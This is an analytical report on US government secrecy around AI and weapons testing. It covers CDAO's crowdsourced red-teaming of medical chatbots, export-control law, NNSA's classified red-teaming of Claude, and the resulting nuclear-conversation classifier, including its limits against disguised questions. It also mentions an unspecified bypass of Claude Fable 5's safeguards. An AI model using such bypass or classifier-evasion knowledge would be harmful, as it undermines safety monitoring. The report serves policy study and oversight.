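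Members of Congress also objected, and in December 2022 closed the gap in the law. A director who submits a classified or CUI report must now also give Congress a version that "does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". In January 2023, DOT&E dropped the two-version system and again published detailed accounts of problems with major weapons, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The new law left DOT&E little choice, so the reversal does not prove that its officials had come to think the earlier restrictions were unnecessary.

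### AI in the latest public report

The most recent edition, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), runs to more than 370 pages, most of them organized by weapon program, and has no chapter on AI. Any result about an AI component would therefore appear under the name of the aircraft, vehicle or software system that uses it. A researcher who wants to know how military image classifiers fail would first have to find out which programs use them.

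In the chapter on test resources, DOT&E treats AI mainly as something testers need to prepare for. It wants more staff skilled in software integration and data analysis, so that testers can collect enough data to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It also calls for simulated test ranges for autonomous systems. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reported a similar concern from the previous edition, that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against emerging technologies such as AI. Some AI results may be missing from the public reports because nobody has run the tests.

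The 2026 report lists one item closer to what civilian safety researchers study, a report titled "Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability" that DOT&E completed for the Senate Armed Services Committee. DOT&E uses "survivability" to cover cyberattacks and electronic interference as well as bombs and bullets, so the document may deal with some of the same attacks as GARD and SABER. The annual report's summary does not describe the document's contents.

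The summary does give overall results for the weapons that DOT&E evaluated:

| DOT&E's verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective in its missions | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable (reliable, safe and usable) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

With so few systems in 2025, the changes could easily be due to which weapons happened to be ready for evaluation. DOT&E also had too little data to reach at least one of these verdicts in 10 of the year's 28 evaluation reports. The summary doesn't separate AI-enabled systems from the rest, so readers can't tell whether the AI-enabled ones did better or worse.

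The Pentagon is more open about how to test AI than about the results. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), from a different Department of Defense testing office, carries Distribution Statement A, so anyone may read it. A civilian laboratory can copy a recommended method, but without the test results it cannot learn which methods caught serious failures and which wasted the testers' time.

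### Fewer people to find failures

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate work that was redundant or not required by law. His memorandum estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. Authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to an August 2026 letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), which cites Congress's auditors at GAO. The order also ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that managed the Pentagon's raw test data.

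GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff took on more programs, including some in fields they did not know well. They lost access to test data for about two months, and cuts to secure workspaces made it harder to oversee classified programs. Staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

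DOT&E's list of programs under oversight also shrank, from 265 to 173 by GAO's count. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* gives a reduction of 99, based on different starting and ending totals. DOT&E says it merged some entries and removed others after a review, so the drop overstates how many weapons lost all oversight.

The office also sees few of the efforts in the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for prototypes and urgent purchases. As of February 2026, its list included only 15 of roughly 110. DOT&E staff worried that the armed services could use the faster route to avoid some operational tests. AI products seem likely candidates for this route because their developers update them often, but GAO's figures don't show how many of the 110 efforts use AI.

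Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the cuts as a sign that the Pentagon wanted to adopt AI faster, without its long-standing safety checks. The comment appeared in the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. The memorandum's stated aim was to remove redundant work. GAO did not measure the effect on AI systems separately.

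For civilian researchers, the loss of testers could matter more than a CUI marking. An official can lift a marking years later, and in the meantime people with access can fix the problem. If nobody runs the test, there is no finding to release. Congress has since told the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job, but the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*

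### More than 800 findings on medical chatbots

CDAO's medical exercise was part of its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program, which recruits large groups of people to look for flaws in AI systems. The program had already run an exercise in spring 2024 that paid a bounty, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, ran the medical exercise with help from the Defense Health Agency and the office that manages the military's health records.

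More than 200 people took part in the pilot, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the armed services and the military's medical university. They compared how well three popular language models summarized clinical notes and answered questions as a medical advice chatbot. Their prompts imitated real situations but used fictional patients. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes biases* reported that the participants produced over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

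A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some of the biases related to demographics, but shared little else about what the participants had found. The spokesperson also declined to name the models, saying the organizers had masked the models' identities "to prevent bias and ensure data anonymity during the evaluation". Masking is good practice while people are comparing models, because someone who trusts a famous brand may overlook its mistakes, but that reason no longer applies once the comparison is over. The Pentagon may have wanted to avoid harming a supplier's reputation, or may have promised the companies anonymity, but it gave neither explanation.

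The total of 800 is hard to interpret without the number of answers participants examined. If 200 people each wrote 10 prompts and sent every prompt to all three models, they would have collected 6,000 answers, and 800 findings would mean a problem in about 13% of them. With 50 prompts each, the rate would be under 3%. The public total also doesn't show how many findings were duplicates, how many could have hurt a patient, or whether most came from one model.

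CDAO said the exercise would lead to benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and tools, and to a playbook for running similar exercises elsewhere in the department. It did not promise to publish either. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public release of the findings, the benchmark data or the models' names. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* still described the study as "yet-unpublished" in November 2025, but this is weak evidence on its own because the passage relays what the chatbot Copilot said about military medicine.

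Some secrecy would make the benchmark more useful. If CDAO published every test question, companies could train their models on the answers and score well without making the models safer. NIST kept TrojAI's test models hidden for a similar reason. But CDAO could withhold most of the questions and still publish a sample, along with the rate of each kind of failure. Patient privacy should not prevent this, since the cases were fictional.

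Civilian groups have published similar exercises. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes a workshop in which each team had at least one physician and one computer scientist or engineer. The organizers asked for realistic prompts rather than artificial attacks, and published the invented medical notes they gave participants. Researchers from the University of Toronto and other institutions reported on another workshop in *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025). Civilian researchers can therefore study most of the same problems without CDAO's data, but they lack the knowledge of its military clinicians, who may have tested situations that civilian doctors rarely see.

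The mistakes that participants found in 2024 are probably much less useful now, because companies have since replaced the models. The prompts would stay useful longer, because a researcher could run them on current models to see which problems have disappeared and which have persisted through several generations.

### Why a cautious official marks too much

CDAO's findings are plausibly CUI, but no public statement confirms it. CUI status is more likely for findings about AI built into weapons. A report on how to fool a drone's object detector would very likely be CUI as controlled technical information. A report on a commercial chatbot that gives poor advice about a fictional patient fits that category less well, and CDAO could also withhold it for commercial reasons or never finish writing it.

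An official who is unsure whether a document qualifies as CUI has good personal reasons to mark it. The official may be blamed if someone publishes the document and an enemy uses it, but marking a harmless document will draw few complaints, because the outsiders who would have used it probably don't know it exists. A CUI marking is also much easier to apply than a classification.

Suppose an AI test report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping an enemy do $10 million of damage, which is an expected cost of $10,000. If publishing it would save civilian laboratories $50,000 in repeated experiments, publication benefits the public overall. But the official who decides whether to restrict the report gains nothing from those savings. Adding a restrictive marking takes little effort, so the official may do it to avoid even a small chance of a career-ending mistake. Marking the whole document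 may also be quicker than separating out the sensitive paragraphs.

In July 2026 the Pentagon refused to approve public release of GAO's annual report on the F-35, telling the auditors that the entire report was controlled unclassified information (CUI). Jon Ludwigson of GAO told Bloomberg that this had not happened to any of GAO's acquisition reviews in two decades of yearly F-35 reports, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026). A stricter attitude at the Pentagon is at least as likely an explanation as unusually sensitive content, since the auditors had written about the same aircraft for 20 years without this problem.

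Prominent cases such as the F-35 report and the 2021 weapons report can't show how often officials mark harmless documents, and neither can contractors' complaints about inconsistent marking. To estimate the rate, auditors would need to check a random sample of CUI documents to see whether each contained information from an approved category. They would also need to sample unmarked documents, since officials who mark carelessly may leave sensitive information unprotected too. For AI assurance, the sample would have to include enough AI test reports to compare them with other technical documents.

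Researchers can request an unpublished AI test report under the Freedom of Information Act if they know enough about it to ask for it. The Pentagon cannot refuse a request solely because the report is marked CUI, but it may be able to refuse under one of the law's exemptions.

### When harmless details add up

Officials have a serious argument for caution, since facts that are harmless separately can reveal a weakness when combined. Suppose a contract notice names the company that supplies a drone's object detector. The company's published research shows that its detectors often miss partly covered vehicles, and a test report mentions that the drone did poorly in woodland. An enemy could reasonably conclude that parking under trees is a good way to hide from the drone, even though each author may have had no reason to withhold the one fact they published.

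The Pentagon used this argument when DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website on July 30, 2026. The department said that adversaries could use AI and other tools to compile scattered unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. A defense official told Responsible Statecraft that the reports were now on a secure network for authorized personnel. Readers need a Common Access Card, an identity card for military and government staff and some contractors.

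The concern about AI is plausible. A language model can search thousands of pages for references to one component much faster than an analyst can, and it can connect documents that use different names for the same system. A new report therefore reveals more than it would have 10 years ago.

It is a much weaker reason for removing old reports. Foreign intelligence services have had up to 25 years to copy them, and many describe equipment that the armed forces have since repaired or retired. As of August 17, the files were still on the Pentagon's website for anyone who had their addresses, according to POGO, which posted its own collection of links. The removal mainly made the reports harder for ordinary readers, including civilian researchers, to find.

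The argument is also hard to limit, because almost any true statement about a weapon could be part of a larger picture. Officials would need to explain what a detail adds to the information already available, and whether the weakness still exists. By that standard, they could justify withholding a new AI system's failure rate in fog until its developers had lowered it. They would have more trouble justifying secrecy about a commercial chatbot's faults, since an adversary can usually open an account and look for them.

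POGO argues that the removal appears to violate federal law. Besides the requirement for a version without controls, it cites a statute that requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must by law send to Congress. In their letter of August 12, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and explain what analysis led to the decision. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) covered their request at the end of the month.

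DOT&E previously took its reports offline after the September 11 attacks and reposted the editions for fiscal years 1999 through 2009 about eight years later, according to POGO's *The Pentagon Director of Test and Evaluation Annual Report for FY2010*. No similar reversal appears to have been reported since July 2026. The next edition is due by January 31, 2027. The defense official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not clarify whether future reports would be available only on the secure network.

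## United States v. Roth and the export rules on research

The Pentagon can limit who reads a test report by moving it to a secure network. Export law also limits whom researchers may tell about their own results, even inside one university laboratory. In September 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a former professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, of breaking that law by sharing data from an Air Force drone project with two foreign graduate students and taking some of it to China. The project concerned plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to change how air flows over an aircraft. Although it did not involve AI, the same law applies to a team that finds a flaw in a military drone's vision system.

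### The drone project and the two students

Roth was a consultant to Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company that he partly owned. In May 2004 the Air Force gave the company a contract to design the actuators, and later a second one to test them in a wind tunnel and on a non-military aircraft. The money came from the Pentagon's applied research budget. Roth knew that this implied export controls, according to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in the case, *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011). He also signed a subcontract acknowledging that the second phase was subject to those controls. The contract terms barred foreign nationals from the project.

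Roth nevertheless proposed two graduate assistants: Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. Daniel Sherman, a former student of Roth's who helped run the company, objected to Dai. He and Roth agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. But Dai eventually got the project's weekly reports and worked with a device the team had developed to test the actuators. An Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, also had access to the device, and Roth wanted him to take over from Dai.

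That plan brought in the university's export control officer, Robin Witherspoon. Roth told her that the project was military but its subject was in the public domain, so the controls did not apply. She concluded that they did apply, and Dai came off the project. She also warned Roth not to take anything from the second phase to China, where he was about to lecture. He went in May 2006 with a printed weekly report, more reports on a flash drive, and a laptop containing a proposal to DARPA that included controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files there. But Roth had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

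The jury found Roth guilty on all 17 counts: one of conspiracy, 15 of exporting defense articles and services without a license, and one of wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions in January 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal that October, according to JD Supra. He began serving the sentence in 2012. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *University professor is Arms Control Act violator* calls the case the first conviction for a "deemed" export, meaning one that takes place inside the United States.

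### Why Roth lost his appeal

Roth argued that his data did not concern a military item. The next tests would have used a commercial aircraft, and he left the project before anyone put an actuator on any aircraft. The judges replied that the regulations cover information required to design and develop a weapon as well as to build it, so the controls apply from the earliest stage. They applied to Roth's data because the project's final goal was a military drone. The judges could decide whether the regulations covered his data, but by statute no court may review the government's decision to put an item on its list of weapons.

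He also argued that the jury should have had to find that he knew the items were on that list. The Sixth Circuit held that he only had to know that what he was doing was unlawful. Most other appeals courts that had considered the question agreed, though one appeared to require more. The trial judge had told the jury that a person who acts by mistake, or in the honest belief that the conduct is lawful, does not commit this crime. (The government can still impose civil penalties for honest mistakes.)

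Roth had warnings from his business partner and his university, and in his subcontract, so his conviction is poor evidence that a professor who misreads the rules in good faith risks prison. It does show that working on a campus with students does not by itself protect a researcher.

In June 2008, a month after Roth's indictment, the Pentagon issued its memorandum treating most applied research on university campuses as fundamental. The memorandum would probably not have helped him, because the Air Force had contracted with a company, marked several of the reports as export controlled, and excluded foreign nationals in the contract terms.

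### Two sets of rules on sharing knowledge

The State Department controls exports of weapons through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the rules at issue in Roth's case. The Commerce Department controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, through the Export Administration Regulations. Both departments regulate knowledge about an item as well as the item, and both exempt published information and fundamental research.

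| | State Department | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Weapons and related items on the US Munitions List | Dual-use items, with the most sensitive on the Commerce Control List |
| Knowledge | "Technical data" required to design, make, test, repair or modify a listed item | "Technology" required to develop, produce or use an item, plus source code |
| Published information | Exempt once it is generally available to the public, for example in libraries or at open conferences | Exempt once anyone can get it and pass it on, including online |
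| Fundamental research | Exempt at accredited US universities, if they have accepted no limits on publication | Exempt at any institution, if the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so |

A nonprofit safety group or an AI company can use the Commerce Department's exemption for fundamental research, but not the State Department's. Neither exemption covers controlled material that a sponsor gives the research team. For example, export rules may restrict the drone software a team needs for a study even if they don't restrict the study itself.

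Under the Commerce Department's rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. For example, showing a controlled design to a Chinese student in the next office has the same legal effect as sending it to China. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

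The State Department's rule is stricter than Commerce's because it counts every country in which the person has held citizenship. If a student gave up Iranian citizenship and became Canadian, Commerce would treat the student as Canadian, while the State Department would treat the student as both Iranian and Canadian. The State Department's policy is to deny licenses for Iran and China.

### How a publication limit costs a project its exemption

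Suppose a university group with many foreign students is building a trojan detector under an open grant. It trains the detector on public models and plans to publish everything. Neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department controls the results, so the students can share code and unfinished findings without checking anyone's citizenship.

A defense company then offers the group a subcontract to continue the work. The subcontract includes the Pentagon's usual disclosure clause, and the university's share of the work does not qualify for the clause's exception. If the group signs, it can no longer publish freely, so its new results lose the fundamental research exemption under both sets of rules. The code and papers it has already published stay exempt.

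The group doesn't automatically need a license at this point. The university's export control officer has to work out whether either department controls the new results. A detector for ordinary commercial models would probably fall into Commerce's category for items that are not on its control list, and most foreign students could keep working on it. But the group could no longer rely on one simple rule and would need separate judgments about particular files and students.

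The problem becomes serious if the sponsor adds models from a military drone. The new results may then be technical data under the State Department's rules, and a Chinese student could not see them without a license, which the department would almost certainly refuse. If the sponsor later approves a paper and the group publishes it, anyone may read it, including that student, who by then will have missed the months of work that led to it.

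Some kinds of review do not bring research under export controls. Under Commerce's rules, a sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent application or remove its own proprietary information. An agency may also ask to see a draft if it cannot block publication.

### A flaw in a drone's vision system

The export rules apply much more clearly to a report on a fielded military drone than to one on a general-purpose detector. Military drones are on the Munitions List, and technical data includes information required to test, repair or modify them. A report very likely qualifies as technical data if it shows that a certain painted pattern hides trucks from the drone's cameras and gives the measurements an engineer would need to fix the problem.

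The reasoning in Roth's case also makes it hard to avoid the controls by starting on civilian equipment. If a team tests patterns on a commercial drone to improve a military one, the early data can be controlled too. A civilian team with no military project in view is in a far better position if it finds the same flaw in a public image model. Its result concerns a general-purpose program that anyone can download, even if a military drone also uses it. The case is harder if the team knows which drone uses the model and wants to name it in the paper.

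### Controls on model weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of some AI models to its control list as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a larger regulation on AI chips. The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it exempted models with openly available weights and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The control would not have affected most academic work on trojans, because researchers outside the large companies mainly study small or open models.

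Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the regulation, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it would not enforce it. The regulation stayed legally in effect, as GAO pointed out in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), though many accounts describe the announcement as a repeal. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the regulation on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The repeal deleted the list entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

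The new regulation controls computing power instead. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. As of December 2026, the control list has no entry specifically for model weights. The weights of a model made for a weapon can still count as technical data under the State Department's rules.

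Commerce had shown that it could restrict a commercial model without a list entry. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Commerce had often used such letters for chip exports to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter covered access by foreign nationals anywhere in the world to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that this included its own foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

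Anthropic understood that the government was reacting to a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. A finding about the model's safety had led to an order that left outside safety researchers, including Americans, unable to test it.

Two weeks later, Commerce let listed organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5, but kept its restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

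The legal dispute depends on whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives any technology. Commerce said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The user of a chatbot sees only its answers. Commerce could reply that a rival can collect enough answers to train an imitation, a process called distillation. This reply is unconvincing, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. An engineer can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough effort, yet the rule on deemed exports does not cover finished programs.

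The argument for control is stronger when a foreign researcher can examine the weights, since the weights and architecture together are the whole working model. A colleague who looks inside a closed model for hidden behavior needs that access, so a future control on weights could affect this work more than it affects tests run through a chat window. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued over the letter on June 23, but no court appears to have settled the question. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce could still write a general control, using a temporary category in its list, once it decides which technical features of a model concern it.

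### Bernstein and the right to publish code

A license requirement can also stop a researcher from publishing, which may conflict with the American constitution's protection of free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption software with a paper explaining it. Export rules restricted this, so he sued. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit majority held in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that the restrictions violated the First Amendment. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas, but stressed that not all software is expression, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999).

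Judge Bright joined the narrow majority because programmers can use encryption code to communicate with each other, but he saw merit in the dissenting judge's view that source code often is not expressive. According to Internet Library, he suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion before it could protect anyone else. The government then loosened its rules on publishing encryption code before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but the litigation ended in 2003 without restoring his victory. The Sixth Circuit set a more durable precedent in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code, though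 it did not strike down the export rules.

The source code of a trojan detector fits this argument well, because other researchers read it to learn how the method works. Model weights fit it less well, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation, although developers do publish them for others to study. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

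Bernstein wanted to publish his own work, but a team that has agreed to let a sponsor review its papers would have a harder time in court because it accepted that limit in return for money. The exemptions for published information and fundamental research are more useful to most AI researchers than the constitutional argument because they apply without a lawsuit.

### Who can join an open or restricted project

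TrojAI let foreign universities apply for funding, while SABER excluded non-US organizations. Restrictions on foreign participation also affect research within American universities. A professor can give any part of an open project to any student, but may have to choose students by citizenship for a restricted one. The contract for a restricted project can exclude foreign nationals even from work that export law would let them do.

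Roth's attempt shows how hard it is to divide the work in a small laboratory. Bonds and Dai had the same professor and were working on the same problem, and Dai ended up with the reports. An AI group would have to separate its code, data and computer accounts, and keep restricted results out of the weekly meeting, where students usually find out why an experiment failed. If five of a group's eight students are on visas, a restricted contract might leave three to do the work, and they could not discuss it freely with the others.

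Some indirect evidence suggests that this would affect a large part of the field. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites figures from the think tank MacroPolo showing that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, and that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading AI companies are foreign-born. The paper concludes that a ban on foreign nationals would bar most engineers at these companies from their employers' best models.

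That conclusion goes too far. Many people born abroad are now US citizens or permanent residents, whom these rules do not treat as foreign, and some who trained abroad were already Americans. The figures also cover companies and the most prominent researchers, not university groups, where more of the staff are students on temporary visas. No study appears to have counted how many university AI groups turn down restricted defense work because of their foreign students, or how many accept it and leave those students out. Universities could make a first estimate from their records of declined awards, if those records give the reason.

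## Government testing of commercial AI models with classified knowledge

Judging whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon requires knowing how the weapons work, and in the United States much of that knowledge is secret. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models for this risk. Anthropic later used the agency's advice to build a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations. A civilian office in the Commerce Department also tests commercial models, under agreements that allow classified work. Since June 2026, however, the National Security Agency (NSA) has led the assessment of how useful a model would be to hackers.

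### Knowledge that is secret from its creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats most US nuclear secrets differently from other classified information, placing them in a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies or removes it.

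Lawyers often call Restricted Data "born secret" because a new fact about weapon design belongs to the category as soon as someone discovers it. Other information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. The Act's wording covers even a private citizen who works from public sources. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an uncleared writer's article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after others published similar material, so the courts never settled whether the rule can bind people who have had no access to government secrets.

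The rule makes language models harder to test. A model trained on public text could, in principle, combine scattered facts into a correct statement about weapon design that the government still considers secret. The developer's staff might be unable to tell whether the statement was correct, and a government scientist who confirmed it could be disclosing Restricted Data. An ordinary red team can look for suspicious answers, but it needs cleared experts to grade them.

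### From secret tests to a filter on Claude

NNSA's red team first tested whether people could misuse Claude 3 Sonnet, for example to develop weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. The pilot then moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run through February 2025. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA appears to have published what the testers asked, how often Claude gave useful answers, or whether the newer model was more dangerous.

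After a year of tests, Anthropic and NNSA began work on a safeguard. NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read, so Anthropic could use some of the lessons from the tests without seeing the secret information behind them.

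Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. Testing it was difficult because NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from NNSA and generated artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

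When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it was already running on a share of Claude's traffic. It flagged some harmless conversations, including discussions of news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified those as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running.

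### What the accuracy figures show

In the test on artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out that the classifier labeled the other 5.2% of concerning prompts benign.

A reader can work out from these percentages roughly what the test set looked like. Every error was a missed concerning prompt, so if h is the share of prompts that were concerning:

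0.052 × h = 0.038

This makes h about 0.73. For example, a set of 231 concerning and 85 benign prompts would produce exactly the published figures if the classifier missed 12 of the concerning ones.

The lack of false alarms is weak evidence because there were so few benign prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.5% of benign nuclear conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 85. Even a much lower rate could be a problem, because real attempts to get weapons advice are presumably very rare. As with rare trojans, most of the flags could then be wrong, and Anthropic would depend on its second tool, or on people, to identify the correct ones.

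The 94.8% probably overstates how well the classifier would do against a determined person. Anthropic adjusted it after each round of feedback and does not mention keeping a set of prompts for a final check, like the holdout models in TrojAI. Axios wrote that the company used the artificial prompts for training as well as testing. Anthropic described those prompts as clear examples and real traffic as "more complex and surprising". Someone seeking forbidden advice would probably disguise the question, but Anthropic gave no separate score for disguised questions. It reported, without giving figures, that the classifier still performed well on real conversations, and no later figures appear to be public as of December 2026.

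### What other companies and outsiders received

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for companies that build the most advanced models, so that other developers could set up similar safeguards with NNSA. It did not specify whether they would get the indicator list, the test prompts or the classifier. Even a description of the method could save them time, because Anthropic found the technical work easier than getting a security agency and a private company to cooperate when each had its own limits on sharing information. There appears to be no public record of which other companies have built such a classifier.

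Independent researchers have only Anthropic's description of the classifier. They cannot read the indicators or the test prompts, or send the classifier conversations to learn which ones it flags. Experimenting with Claude as an ordinary user would not help much either. Anthropic describes the classifier as monitoring traffic, so users may not notice when it flags their conversations.

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist with a background in nuclear safety who criticized the cuts to weapons testing, doubts that the classifier serves any purpose. Khlaaf called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "a magic trick and security theater". Khlaaf argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

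This argument is not decisive, because a weapon builder lacks more than secrets. A model can also help by finding and explaining public information or by solving ordinary engineering problems. NNSA's testers are in the best position to know how much Claude helps in these ways. Because they have not published even a general conclusion, outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier addresses a serious danger or a very small one.

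### A civilian testing office

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests commercial models for a wider range of dangers. It is part of NIST, the civilian agency that ran TrojAI's tests. Companies take part voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the center in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST (2026) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred term for AI.

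Developers often give the center models with reduced or no safeguards, which lets testers measure what the models can do without filters blocking them. Specialists from other agencies may join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. No list of classified tests appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how many the center has run or on which models.

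Outsiders may also have trouble checking the terms of the center's agreements with companies. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cited press reports that the center had removed documents about those agreements, and asked the commerce secretary why in a letter.

The center's annual budget is about $10 million, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November. Its last permanent director resigned in July after about three months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political pressure could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think the arrangement could bring it more attention and money.

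### The NSA's classified benchmark

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides whether a model passes the threshold to become a "covered frontier model", after consulting several other officials. NIST is consulted on setting up the process, but the order does not name it among those the NSA must consult about the decision.

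Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing. But Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that a developer cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. The developer may also never learn the result, because agencies have to share assessments only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA would label models using a benchmark "you can't see or contest".

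In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models, but did not name the companies taking part in the voluntary program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The White House left open-weight models out of the program, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The NSA can download those models once they are public, so it mainly loses the chance to test them before release.

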